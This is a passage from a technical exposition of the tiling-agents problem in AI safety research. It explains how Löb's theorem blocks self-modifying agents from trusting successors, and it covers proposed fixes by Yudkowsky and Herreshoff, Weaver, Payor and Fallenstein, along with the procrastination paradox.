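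Ahrenbach's logics also have a problem with knowledge. They keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and these lead to a contradiction if some sentence D is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know D. But this conclusion is equivalent to D, so D is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. Philosophers call this contradiction the knower paradox, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a humanlike agent must be able to consider sentences about itself, so he would have to give up either the axiom or the rule.

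Belief has no such axiom, so the paradox doesn't affect it in the same way. But for the same reason, a logic of belief doesn't help A1. To license A0, A1 has to infer "this action achieves the goal" from "A0 believes that this action achieves the goal", and Reasonable Belief doesn't allow that inference. For example, A0 might write 2 and 3 in the reasonable but false belief that the right register doubles whatever it receives.

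## Agents with a different action criterion

A1 can't license a successor that shares its theory, because its action criterion requires a proof that building A0 is safe, and A1 can prove only that A0 will act on the basis of a proof. The designs that follow keep the same theory for parent and successor but change the sentence they must prove before acting.

Safe(b) stands for b̄ → (∅ ∨ G), which means "if the agent takes action b, the outcome is the fallback or the goal". The old criterion lets an agent take b only if it has concluded Safe(b). A new criterion replaces Safe(b) with a sentence that must be weak enough for A1 to prove it about building A0, but strong enough that no agent can prove it about writing 3 and 5.

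### Safe, or provably within the same rule

Anyone who trusts the theory T would accept a proof that an action is provably safe as readily as a proof that it is safe. The same goes for a proof that it is provably provably safe, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a rule that tries to cover all these cases at once by referring to itself:

ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □⌜ψ(b)⌝

An agent may take action b only if it has concluded ψ(b), which means "b is safe, or T proves ψ(b)". Suppose T proves ψ(b). Then either b is safe or T proves ψ(b), and in the second case the same two options apply again. It seems that this chain must end with a proof that b is safe.

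It doesn't have to end. Let c again be the action of writing 3 and 5:

1. T proves □⌜ψ(c)⌝ → (Safe(c) ∨ □⌜ψ(c)⌝), because any sentence implies "this or that" when it is one of the two.
2. T proves □⌜ψ(c)⌝ → ψ(c), by the definition of ψ.
3. T proves ψ(c), by Löb's theorem.

The argument does not depend on whether c is safe, so it works for every action, and the rule permits them all. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Löb's theorem shows that it is. The rule ψ is in effect a Henkin sentence with an added alternative, Safe(b), that the proof does not use.

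The agent that writes 3 and 5 under this rule makes no logical mistake. Safe(c) is false, but □⌜ψ(c)⌝ is true, so ψ(c) is true. T is still sound, and the agent loses $1000 by acting on a true theorem. Rewording the rule doesn't help, since the same three lines apply to any sentence that T proves equivalent to "Safe(b), or this sentence is provable".

### Proofs of proofs, to any finite depth

The obvious repair is to insist that the stack of proofs has a bottom. Write □<sup>k</sup>⌜φ⌝ for φ with k layers of "T proves that" in front of it, so that □<sup>0</sup>⌜φ⌝ is φ and □<sup>2</sup>⌜φ⌝ is "T proves that T proves φ". The new rule lets an agent take b only if it has concluded

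∃k: □<sup>k</sup>⌜Safe(b)⌝

Reasoning outside T, we can show that this rule is safe. If A0 takes action b, then T proves that some such k exists, and since T's theorems are true, such a k does exist. If k is 2, for example, then T proves that T proves Safe(b). It follows that T proves Safe(b), and hence that b is safe. No agent that follows the rule will therefore write 3 and 5.

The trouble comes when A1 reasons about A0. By reading A0's program, A1 learns

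∀b: b̄ → □⌜∃k: □<sup>k</sup>⌜Safe(b)⌝⌝

A1's own rule requires a statement that begins with ∃k, but this one has a □ before the ∃k. If A0's proof gave a specific depth, A1 could count the extra □ as one more level, because a proof of □<sup>5</sup>⌜Safe(b)⌝ is a stack of depth 6. But A0 may act on a proof that some depth exists, even if the proof doesn't specify which. To remove the outer □, A1 would have to prove that if T proves that b meets the rule, then b meets the rule. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves meet the rule.

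Nonstandard numbers give some idea of what goes wrong. T can't rule out structures in which the k asserted to exist is nonstandard, meaning an extra element beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, removing the k layers one at a time never reaches Safe(b).

A designer might avoid the ∃k by giving the agent separate permissions to act if it proves Safe(b), □⌜Safe(b)⌝, □□⌜Safe(b)⌝, and so on. According to Weaver, such a list is enough for the machine whose assistant reports that a proof exists, and for the machine whose own proof is too long to write out. But he also gives a counterexample, suggested by Cameron Freer, in which an agent can prove "b is safe, or T proves that b is safe" but can't prove either half or anything else on the list. The action is safe in both cases, yet the agent has no permission to take it. The ∃k rule handles this example, since one half gives depth 0 and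 the other depth 1, but it still leaves A1 stuck.

The agent also can't ignore every "T proves that". Weaver points out that PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves that 0 = 1", which is a form of Gödel's second theorem. Deleting the references to proof turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false, so an agent that treated the two sentences as interchangeable could act on a falsehood.

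### One rule for the world and another for the self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a rule that does get past the Löbian obstacle. It sorts actions into two kinds. Out(b) means that b affects the world outside the agent, and Self(b) means that b changes the agent's own program. The rule is

ψ(b) ↔ [Out(b) → (b̄ → G)] ∧ [Self(b) → (b̄ → ∀c: (c̄ → □⌜ψ(c)⌝))]

where c stands for any action open to the agent after the change. For an outward action, the agent must prove that the action achieves the goal. For a change to itself, it must prove that afterward it will take only actions that T proves to meet this same rule.

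Suppose A1 wants to rewrite itself as A0, which uses the same theory T and the same rule. A1 has to prove that if it makes the change, A0 will take an action c only if T proves ψ(c). It can prove this by reading A0's program. In the direct argument, this was only the first step, and A1 then had to show that whatever A0 proves about its actions is true. The split rule lets A1 stop after the first step, so it doesn't need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. A0 can license its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

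The rule doesn't reduce to a Henkin sentence, because the outward half contains no □. For the action of writing 3 and 5, ψ(c) just means c̄ → G, and proving that requires reasoning about the registers. Whichever version finally writes to the registers has proved in T that doing so achieves G, so people who trust T can trust the whole sequence of rewrites.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* rejects this solution anyway, because it violates the naturalistic principle, which requires a single rule for all actions. An agent is made of the same material as its environment, and the boundary between them can move. For example, a spare processor on a shelf is part of the environment but becomes part of A1 once A1 plugs it in, and it isn't clear which half of the rule should govern plugging it in. The paper also argues that the boundary is unsafe to rely on. If the rule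 forbids some change to the agent's program, the agent might build an external device that makes the change, and building the device would count as an outward action under the rule.

In this formula, the half about outward actions is often too strict to permit such a device. Suppose A1 wants to run A0's program on a separate machine. Building the machine is an outward action, so A1 must prove that building it achieves G, which requires trusting A0's proofs. A1 may install the program on its own chip but not on an identical chip across the room. The half about self-modification is too lenient. It covers only what the agent does after the change, so it permits the installation even if the installation itself writes a 3 into the left register.

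Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2012, in the comments under Benya Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Fallenstein had posed a game in which a player repeatedly decides whether to let another program make the next decision. One approach is quining, in which a program contains a description of its own source code and uses it to recognize safe successors. Wei Dai, another commenter, extended this to faster or smaller programs that provably behave the same way. Yudkowsky replied that all the quining approaches he and Herreshoff had tried treated "modify self" and "do something in environment" differently. Such an agent couldn't build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the copy wouldn't get the special treatment given to self-modification.

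He also suspected that the approach works only when the parent knows exactly what its successor will do, which would violate the Vingean principle. A commenter showed otherwise with a version of the game in which each new program arrives encrypted and the time allowed for decoding it grows each round. The first program could never work out what most of its successors will do, but the rule "accept the next program if it is provably equivalent to this one" still works. So the objection to quining has to rest on the special treatment.

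One might try to remove the boundary by merging the two halves into a single rule. Under this rule, an action must achieve the goal or leave behind an agent that takes only actions that provably meet the same rule.

ψ(b) ↔ (b̄ → (G ∨ ∀c: (c̄ → □⌜ψ(c)⌝)))

Löb's theorem defeats this version too. Suppose T proves that every action meets the rule. Then for any action b, T proves ψ(c) for every later action c, so b meets the rule. T can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every action meets the rule, including writing 3 and 5. In the split rule, the labels Out and Self prevent this by requiring some actions to be justified by their own results.

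How much the naturalistic principle matters depends on what the agent can do. If a program can change itself only by writing to one block of memory, a designer may be able to prove that those writes affect nothing else, in which case the split rule would work quite well. The rule is much less suitable for an agent that can buy processors, rent servers or build robots.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that the Löbian obstacle appears only when a design has to satisfy the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles together. Without the Vingean principle, A1 may predict exactly what A0 will write and check the numbers itself. Without the tiling principle, A0 doesn't have to resemble A1, so it can use a weaker theory that A1 can prove sound. Without the naturalistic principle, self-modification may have its own rule, and A1 needs to prove only that A0 will act on proofs.

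### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's 2013 system keeps a single kind of action and changes what the agent has to prove about it. The agent may act on a proof that a sentence is "assertible", which is weaker than a proof of the sentence itself. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, this justification would be a proof, meaning a conclusive argument that need not belong to any particular formal theory.

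Weaver writes assertibility as a box. To keep it separate from provability in T, write W⌜φ⌝ for "φ is assertible". He adds W to the language of arithmetic, along with axioms that include the following:

- W⌜A or B⌝ holds exactly when W⌜A⌝ or W⌜B⌝ does, and likewise for "and".
- "Every n has this property" is assertible exactly when, for every n, "n has this property" is assertible.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
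- A → W⌜A⌝. Weaver calls this capture.

Weaver's system leaves out the reverse of capture, W⌜A⌝ → A, which he calls release. He omits it because accepting it would mean treating all justifications as valid, including any that depend on release, which is circular. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. The system keeps that assumption for ordinary arithmetic, but not for sentences that contain W.

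Both precautions matter for a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not assertible". Capture is enough to prove "not D", and adding release would produce the knower paradox, as in Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge. Without release, the argument stops at "not D", but if sentences about W had to be true or false, it could continue to a proof that a contradiction is assertible.

One further axiom states that all the system's main axioms are assertible. With it, the whole system, T<sub>W</sub>, can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Each axiom is assertible and each step of a proof preserves assertibility, so the last line is assertible too. T<sub>W</sub> also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because without release T<sub>W</sub> can't conclude from this that it is consistent.

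Weaver then adds the rule that if a sentence A would permit an agent to take an action, W⌜A⌝ permits it too. An assistant's report that it has proved A is now enough for the agent to act, because whatever T<sub>W</sub> proves is assertible. Freer's example also works, because from "A, or A is provable" the agent can derive that A is assertible in either case. If the agent proves that it can prove "n has this property" for every n, it can conclude that "every n has this property" is assertible. It can then act on the general statement, even though Weaver's own theorem in the previous section ruled out having the agent believe it in such a case.

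Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem is harder, because a parent has to approve its successor's actions before the successor has chosen any. Weaver suggests a chain in which each agent must prove that G is assertible many times over. Write W<sup>κ</sup>⌜G⌝ for G with κ layers of "it is assertible that". The parent may take action b only if it has proved b̄ → W<sup>κ</sup>⌜G⌝. The successor's rule has one layer fewer, κ − 1, and its own successor's rule has κ − 2. Suppose the parent knows that the successor will take some action c. It can reason as follows:

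1. If the successor takes action c, T<sub>W</sub> proves c̄ → W<sup>κ−1</sup>⌜G⌝. The parent gets this from the successor's program.
2. So c̄ → W<sup>κ−1</sup>⌜G⌝ is assertible, because everything T<sub>W</sub> proves is assertible.
3. The sentence "the successor takes action c" is assertible, by capture.
4. So W<sup>κ−1</sup>⌜G⌝ is assertible, which means W<sup>κ</sup>⌜G⌝.

The parent has proved what its rule requires, so it may build the successor. In line 2, assertibility replaces the soundness schema. Both agents use the same theory, and the successor can license another agent in the same way.

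The number of layers falls by one each generation, which resembles the countdown of theories. Weaver avoids running out of layers by never giving κ a value. He adds an infinite list of names for numbers, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, ..., with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. No ordinary whole numbers fit the entire list, since they would have to decrease forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough value of κ<sub>1</sub> satisfies those. So if the theory was consistent before the additions, it remains consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as an unspecified very large number. He accepts that the system is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

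The chain continues forever without any loss of mathematical strength. But no agent in it can conclude that building its successor will achieve G, or that G is assertible once. It can conclude only that G is assertible κ times over, and without release it can't remove even one layer of assertibility.

Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, T<sub>W</sub> never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. He assumes that a similar result holds for the system with actions and goals. If it does, and if the axioms about the world are true, a designer can infer that any action these agents take achieves G. As before, the agents can't use this argument themselves.

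The theorem is necessary because the axioms barely constrain what W means. As Weaver observes, they remain consistent if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1. An agent in the chain therefore can't rule out that every sentence is assertible. The starting theory must also be sound, not just consistent. If it is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", T<sub>W</sub> proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent that acted on assertibility in this theory could justify anything.

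Weaver's derivation also requires the parent to know that the successor will act, which A1 couldn't establish about A0. He suggests redefining the goal so that a failed search counts as acceptable, much as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's fallback does.

### Proving that a proof will exist

More than a decade later, James Payor returned to the idea of asking only that the successor have proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), he applies it to a simpler problem posed by a LessWrong user called cousin_it in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program has to answer one of two questions:

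- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program. Do you accept it as your successor?

A program wins if it accepts the chocolate, every successor it accepts would accept the chocolate, every successor they accept would too, and so on. A program that accepts the chocolate and refuses all successors wins, but it can never improve. A program that accepts the chocolate and only exact copies of itself also wins, but it rejects a copy with one harmless change. The challenge is to write a program that accepts a wide range of successors, including itself, without accepting any that lose.

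Cousin_it first tried a program X that accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. By the definition of winning, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and therefore X accepts Y. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that X accepts Y, whatever Y is. The Henkin-sentence rule fails in the same way.

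His second program, X, counts the steps it takes to lose. Refusing the chocolate means losing in one step, accepting a program that refuses it means losing in two, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. By construction X can't lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step. Then X can't lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and by induction neither can lose in any number of steps. Dai suggested another solution by email, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept.

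Payor starts from the more obvious approach of proving that the successor is a winner. He uses idealized bots whose answers depend on what a theory T can prove, so running time doesn't matter. He calls a bot good if every bot in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. This is equivalent to:

good(X) ↔ X accepts chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, good(Y)

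The first bot accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves good(Y). If T is sound, this bot is good. But to accept itself, it needs a proof that it is good, which comes down to a proof of

∀Y: □⌜good(Y)⌝ → good(Y)

Let Y be a bot that refuses chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so the formula would imply that T doesn't prove a contradiction. A consistent T can't prove that, so the first bot rejects itself.

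Payor's change is to add one □ to the definition:

good*(X) ↔ X accepts chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □⌜good*(Y)⌝

Now X doesn't need to have only good successors. It needs to have only successors for which T has a proof that they meet this same definition. The revised bot accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves good*(Y). To accept itself, it needs a proof of

∀Y: □⌜good*(Y)⌝ → □⌜good*(Y)⌝

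This is trivially true, because both sides are the same. T proves it, and the revised bot accepts itself.

A bot that refuses chocolate fails the first half of good*, which contains no □, so a consistent T can't prove that it is good*. If T is sound, every bot in a chain that starts with the revised bot accepts chocolate. The revised bot accepts only successors that T proves are good*, so those successors are good*, which means they accept chocolate and have only successors that T proves are good*. The argument uses the soundness of T once for each link in the chain. The bot doesn't need to carry out this argument, and it couldn't, because T can't prove its own soundness.

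Payor also shows that the revised bot accepts everything the first bot accepts. Suppose T proves good(X). Then T proves that X accepts chocolate and that any Y it accepts is good. If a bot accepts Y because its search for a proof succeeded, T can verify this, and so can prove good(Y). What remains is to get from a proof of good(Y) to a proof of good*(Y), which is the same claim about the next bot along. Löb's theorem allows T to assume that the claim is provable while proving it. So the theorem that prevents the first bot from accepting itself helps to justify the revised one. The same result gives the revised bot the proof it needs to accept the first bot. If T is sound, the answers are:

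| Bot offered as a successor | First bot | Revised bot |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses chocolate | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accepts chocolate and no successors | Accepts | Accepts |
| The first bot | Rejects | Accepts |
| The revised bot | Rejects | Accepts |
| Accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves that T proves good*(Y) | Rejects | Rejects |

The last row is Payor's own example of a remaining failure. This bot would be a safe successor, since if a sound theory proves that it proves something, it does prove it. But for the revised bot to accept it, T would have to prove that whatever is provably provable is provable. By Löb's theorem, the case of a contradiction would then give a proof in T that T is inconsistent, which a sound theory can't have. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule with proofs of proofs failed for much the same reason, because the parent had one layer of proof too many and couldn't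 remove it.

Payor therefore called his method brittle. It works because he could insert an extra □ just before the point where the successor searches for a proof, and a less tidy successor might have no such place. He considered letting the bot use any number of layers but expected this to cause other difficulties. He credited a user called Giles with proposing the idea 13 years earlier. He also said that the bot still can't trust its own theory in general.

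Payor's tentative explanation is that the first bot requires too much of one proof, which has a fixed length but must certify all future proofs, however long they are. The revised bot needs only a guarantee that a proof will exist for each successor when the time comes, and that proof can be as long as necessary. Payor suspected that Löb's theorem depends on compressing longer proofs into shorter ones in this way, but said he had no clear explanation of why.

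One commenter suggested accepting a small risk that shrinks with each generation. If the first successor has at most a 0.5% chance of going wrong, and that limit halves for each later one, the total risk stays below 1% however long the chain gets. Payor agreed that a realistic version might need probabilities, but he expected that anything probabilities made possible could also work in logic. He also asked why anyone should trust the probabilities on questions of safety. The best approach he knew of was logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, treats its own future estimates as reliable. But its guarantee allows any finite amount of bad behavior before then.

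Another commenter objected that an equation like the one for good* usually has many solutions. A bot built on one solution might trust its exact copies but not bots built on another, which would make the method a form of quining. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem shows that all the solutions are equivalent. Any two versions of good* have identical first halves, and their second halves agree if T proves that the versions agree on every bot. Such a proof would therefore imply that the versions agree, so by Löb's theorem, T proves that they do.

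Payor's method more closely resembles Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's split rule. Accepting chocolate is an outward action, which has to be right in itself, while accepting a successor is a self-modification, which needs only a guarantee of later proofs. The game has a separate question for each, so the bot never has to decide which kind of action it is taking. In the 2013 setup, building an agent falls under the same rule as any other action. Payor thought that his change would adapt to any standard tiling setup he had seen, but the most direct adaptation to this one is the merged rule, "achieve the goal, or leave an agent that acts only on proofs of this rule", which permits everything.

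## An agent that proves its successor safe for a limited number of steps

Payor's method relies on a game with separate questions for chocolate and successors. An older method uses the same rule for every kind of action and the same theory for every generation. Fallenstein proposed it in 2012, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff adapted it to their agents the next year. Each agent proves that its action is safe for a limited but unspecified number of steps.

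In Fallenstein's game, the player starts with one point. Each round, an opponent shows the player a program. The player can keep the points and stop, self-destruct, or double the points and let the program make the next choice. Doubling is safe only if the program will never self-destruct and will never hand control to a program that might. A player that relies on the countdown of ever weaker theories can double only a limited number of times.

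Fallenstein's player instead accepts a program if it can prove that the program is "safe for K steps", meaning that no chain of up to K moves leads to self-destruction, where K is an unspecified number. This player accepts exact copies of itself and copies that search longer for proofs. Fallenstein posted a new version of the argument after a reader pointed out a problem with the first.

The method's name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where a polymorphic function is one piece of code that works on many types of data. Similarly, one can read Fallenstein's theory as any level of the hierarchy PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on.

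### A theory with an unspecified number

Let T be a theory that contains PA, some true axioms about the registers and a new symbol, κ (the Greek letter kappa). κ stands for a natural number, but no axiom gives its value. For each sentence φ, T also has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□⌜φ⌝ → φ[κ−1])

Here □ means "T proves", and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if κ is above 0, whatever T proves holds with κ lowered by one. Suppose T proves that the registers will be in order until time 10 + κ. The axiom then gives "if κ is above 0, the registers will be in order until time 9 + κ". (As with the soundness schema, the agents need a slightly more general form that covers every action and every time at once.)

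The new axiom looks dangerously similar to □⌜φ⌝ → φ, which would make T inconsistent. But as long as T's other axioms are true, an induction shows that T is true whatever number κ stands for:

1. Let κ be 0. Each new axiom begins with the condition κ > 0, which is false, so the axiom is true.
2. Suppose that all of T's axioms are true when κ is 5. Then everything T proves is true when κ is 5.
3. Now let κ be 6. The new axiom for φ requires that if T proves φ, then φ holds with 5 in place of κ. By line 2, it does. So T's axioms are also true when κ is 6.

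The same step leads from any number to the next. T can't carry out this argument itself, because proving that its axioms are true for even one value of κ would prove its own consistency.

T also can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the new axiom for the false sentence 0 = 0′, which contains no κ to lower, would again let T prove its own consistency. An agent that uses T must therefore always allow for κ being 0, in which case the new axioms don't help it.

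κ adds nothing to ordinary mathematics either. Since the new axioms hold automatically when κ is 0, any theorem of T that doesn't mention κ already follows from the other axioms. Fallenstein noticed a similar weakness in the 2012 theory and suggested adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. This remedy isn't available for T, because its soundness axiom covers all its own axioms, and even κ > 0 would make it inconsistent. But a designer who wants more mathematics can start from set theory instead of PA.

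### A rule with a time limit

The action criterion needs a matching time limit. Time passes in steps, and OK(u) means that ∅ or G holds at time u. In the register example, this means that the registers are either untouched or hold 2 and 6. An agent may take action b at time t only if it has concluded

b̄ → (OK(u) for every time u up to t + κ)

An agent that follows this rule won't write 3 and 5 at time 10, because that would violate OK at time 10, which is within the limit even if κ is 0. It also won't set a timer at time 10 that writes 3 and 5 at time 1000, because that violation is within the limit if κ is 990 or more. T's theorems are true for every value of κ, so the agent can't assume that κ is small.

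Now suppose that a parent wants to build a successor at time t. The successor uses the same theory and the same rule, and it can first act at time t + 1. The registers have been untouched so far, and building the successor leaves them untouched. The parent considers two cases:

- **κ is 0.** The parent has to show only that OK holds up to time t. It does, because the successor hasn't acted yet.
- **κ is above 0.** If the successor acts at time t + 1, T proves that its action keeps OK true up to time (t + 1) + κ. By the new axiom, this holds with κ lowered by one, so OK is true up to (t + 1) + (κ − 1), which is t + κ. That is exactly as far as the parent needs.

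If the successor waits longer before acting, its proof covers later times, and the registers stay untouched until it acts. If it never acts, they stay untouched throughout. Every case meets the requirements of the parent's rule, so the parent may build the successor.

The successor's later start makes up for the lost step. Here is how this works over three generations if κ happens to be 3:

| Parent acts at | Parent needs OK up to | Successor acts at | Successor's proof covers times up to | Parent can rely on it up to |
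|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| 11 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| 12 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 15 |

If the first successor could also act at time 10, its proof would cover times up to 13, but the parent could rely on it only up to time 12, one step too few. With the delay, every agent looks κ steps ahead from its own starting time, so the limit moves forward with each generation and the chain never has to end.

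### What the agents can and can't conclude

A designer who believes T's axioms can conclude that these agents are safe forever. Whenever an agent acts, T proves that OK holds up to t + κ, and T's theorems are true for every value of κ, so OK holds at every time. The agents can't use this argument, because it depends on T being true.

The design has the first of the four properties that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. The chain can continue indefinitely, and no generation loses any axioms. If the base theory is set theory, for example, every agent can fully trust proofs in PA. The design also satisfies the naturalistic principle, since an agent applies the same rule to building a successor as to writing to a register.

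It doesn't achieve the other three. Weaver's theorem rules out coherent belief in general statements for any consistent theory of the ordinary kind, and T is one. Self-trust on reflection also fails, because an agent that proves "T proves φ" gets only φ[κ−1], and only if κ is above 0. For the same reason, the agent can't treat other provers equally. If an assistant reports a proof that an action at time 10 is safe up to time 10 + κ, the agent can conclude only that the action is safe up to time 9 + κ if κ is above 0, which isn't enough for it to act. A successor avoids this only because it acts a step later.

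Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought the agent would be in an odd state of mind. Its designers want the registers to stay in order forever, but it proves only that they will stay in order up to an unknown time. When κ is 0, it accepts its successor because none of the successor's actions can happen before the limit. If a person approved a plan because nothing could go wrong before they stopped caring, we would doubt that they understood the purpose of safety, even if a better argument showed that the plan was safe. Fallenstein also wondered in 2012 whether the method was "just a hack" and disliked how much the proof depended on the game's rounds.

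Herreshoff found another way to continue the chain forever, with a different theory for each generation. The nth theory consists of PA and the axioms that if the number n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (standard set theory), then the next theory is sound. PA can check this condition for any particular n by calculation, so each theory proves that the next is sound. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. Albert Visser's infinite series, in Łełyk and Walsh's version, uses the same device. If ZFC is consistent, Herreshoff's theories are too, but Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* points out that they are unsound, because each one proves that ZFC is inconsistent.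 If they didn't prove this, each theory could prove that the chain goes on forever, and would then be inconsistent by an argument like Löb's. Herreshoff's agents therefore trust their successors without a time limit, but falsely believe that the chain will end. The agents that use κ have no false beliefs, but they can't prove anything about safety beyond the limit.

### The procrastination paradox

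Fallenstein and Soares show what can happen when an agent trusts its later reasoning without such a limit. In their 2014 model, an agent makes one observation and then chooses one action. The action includes what the agent does to the outside world and which program it runs next, so even keeping the same program is a choice of successor. The agent has a default action for each observation and departs from it only if it proves that another action has at least as high an expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

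To justify an action that leads to a particular successor, the agent can prove two things:

- If the successor took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the agent's default.
- Whatever the successor actually does will be at least as good as the successor's default.

The second requires the agent to trust the successor's proofs. Suppose the agent has an axiom that lets it trust those proofs even when the successor uses the same theory.

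Now give the agent the goal of pressing a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Its default is to press. The agent can reason as follows:

1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good.
2. If I have such a proof, its conclusion is true, so I will press the button at some later time.
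3. Either way, I will press the button eventually, so waiting now is just as good as pressing.

The agent therefore waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The mistake is that every step relies on a later one and no step is the last. If the agent knew the world would end right after time 100, it would have no later step to rely on at time 100 and would have to press the button then.

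An axiom of full self-trust makes a theory inconsistent, so an agent that uses it can in principle prove anything. But the argument about the button requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, and doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the probabilistic definition of truth from the November 2012 workshop, which MIRI had hoped might help with Löb's theorem, leads to almost the same paradox.

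An agent that uses ordinary set theory (ZFC) presses the button. It can't take the second step because it can't prove that the conclusions of its later proofs will be true. It therefore has no justification for waiting and takes its default action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

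They also found a problem with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite itself only if it proves that doing so is strictly better than keeping its current program. That program acts on proofs in the machine's current theory, and the machine can't rule out that this theory is inconsistent. If it were, the program might by luck use a contradiction to approve the best possible plan, and no rewrite would be strictly better than that. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is worth making. This objection applies to the strict version of Schmidhuber's rule, but his relaxed version is closer to the rule in this model.

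### Goals that have to happen eventually

An agent that uses κ also avoids the paradox. To justify waiting, it would have to prove "if I wait, I will eventually press the button". The procrastinator's argument works if κ is above 0, because the agent can then trust the proof it might have at the next step. But the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case it can't trust that proof. It therefore can't justify waiting in this way, and it presses the button if that is its default.

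But the same caution prevents useful delegation. Suppose the parent can't reach the button but could build a robot that can. Even if the robot's rule lets it act only on a proof that someone will eventually press the button, the parent can't use that proof when κ is 0. The parent can license the robot only by predicting its actions, which the Vingean principle rules out.

Under a rule that accepts the fallback ∅, the parent can build the robot. If an untouched button counts as ∅, the parent has to prove only that at each time up to t + κ, the button will either be untouched or have worked as intended. However, the rule also permits every agent to wait forever and leave the button untouched, even though none of them makes the procrastinator's mistake of believing that someone will press it.

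The two kinds of goal differ in how they can fail. If the registers stop being in order, they do so at a definite time, which some value of κ is large enough to reach. A sound theory that covers every value of κ therefore can't justify an action that leads to such a failure. But a failure to press the button "eventually" doesn't happen at any definite time, because however long the agent has waited, it could still press the button on the next step. Computer scientists make the same distinction between safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

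The distinction also explains why a parent sometimes needs much less than a proof of soundness. Fallenstein modified Herreshoff's sequence so that each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, and the resulting theories are true if ZFC is consistent. Consistency is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world", provided that a calculation can settle whether the world survives up to any given time. Suppose the successor proves that an action will never destroy the world, but the action eventually does. PA could then prove that the world is destroyed by calculating what happens up to that moment. The successor's theory contains PA, so it would prove both claims and be inconsistent. Consistency does not rule out a false proof that someone will eventually press a button, because no finite calculation shows that nobody ever will.

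Each theory in Fallenstein's sequence is weaker than the one before it, since each proves the consistency of the next and the next can't prove its own. From some point on, however, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. The chain can therefore continue indefinitely without the steady loss of strength that occurs in T+7, T+6 and so on.

A deadline turns an eventual goal into one that can fail at a definite time. Suppose the agent must press the button by time 12. Its default is to press, and it may wait at time t only if it proves that waiting won't lead to a missed deadline at any time up to t + κ. At time 11, the agent can reason in two cases:

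- If κ is 0, only the times up to 11 matter, and the deadline hasn't passed.
- If κ is above 0, then at time 12 the agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is safe up to 12 + κ. It can rely on that proof up to 11 + κ, which is enough.

So the agent may wait at time 11. At time 12, waiting would miss the deadline immediately, even if κ is 0, so the agent presses the button.

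Fallenstein and Soares suggest another way to make delay matter, which is to give later rewards less weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the first ten steps is worth at most 1/1024 in total. If one plan is worse than another, a calculation over finitely many steps can show this, because the remaining weight eventually becomes too small to close the gap. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the default then has the same form as a claim that the world is never destroyed, if the rewards and weights are computable. An agent that uses Fallenstein's sequence can therefore trust its successors' proofs of such claims indefinitely, but it must care less about the distant future.

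### An attempt to build it in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, described software that implements part of this reasoning. They used HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can be about all sets or functions, as well as all numbers.

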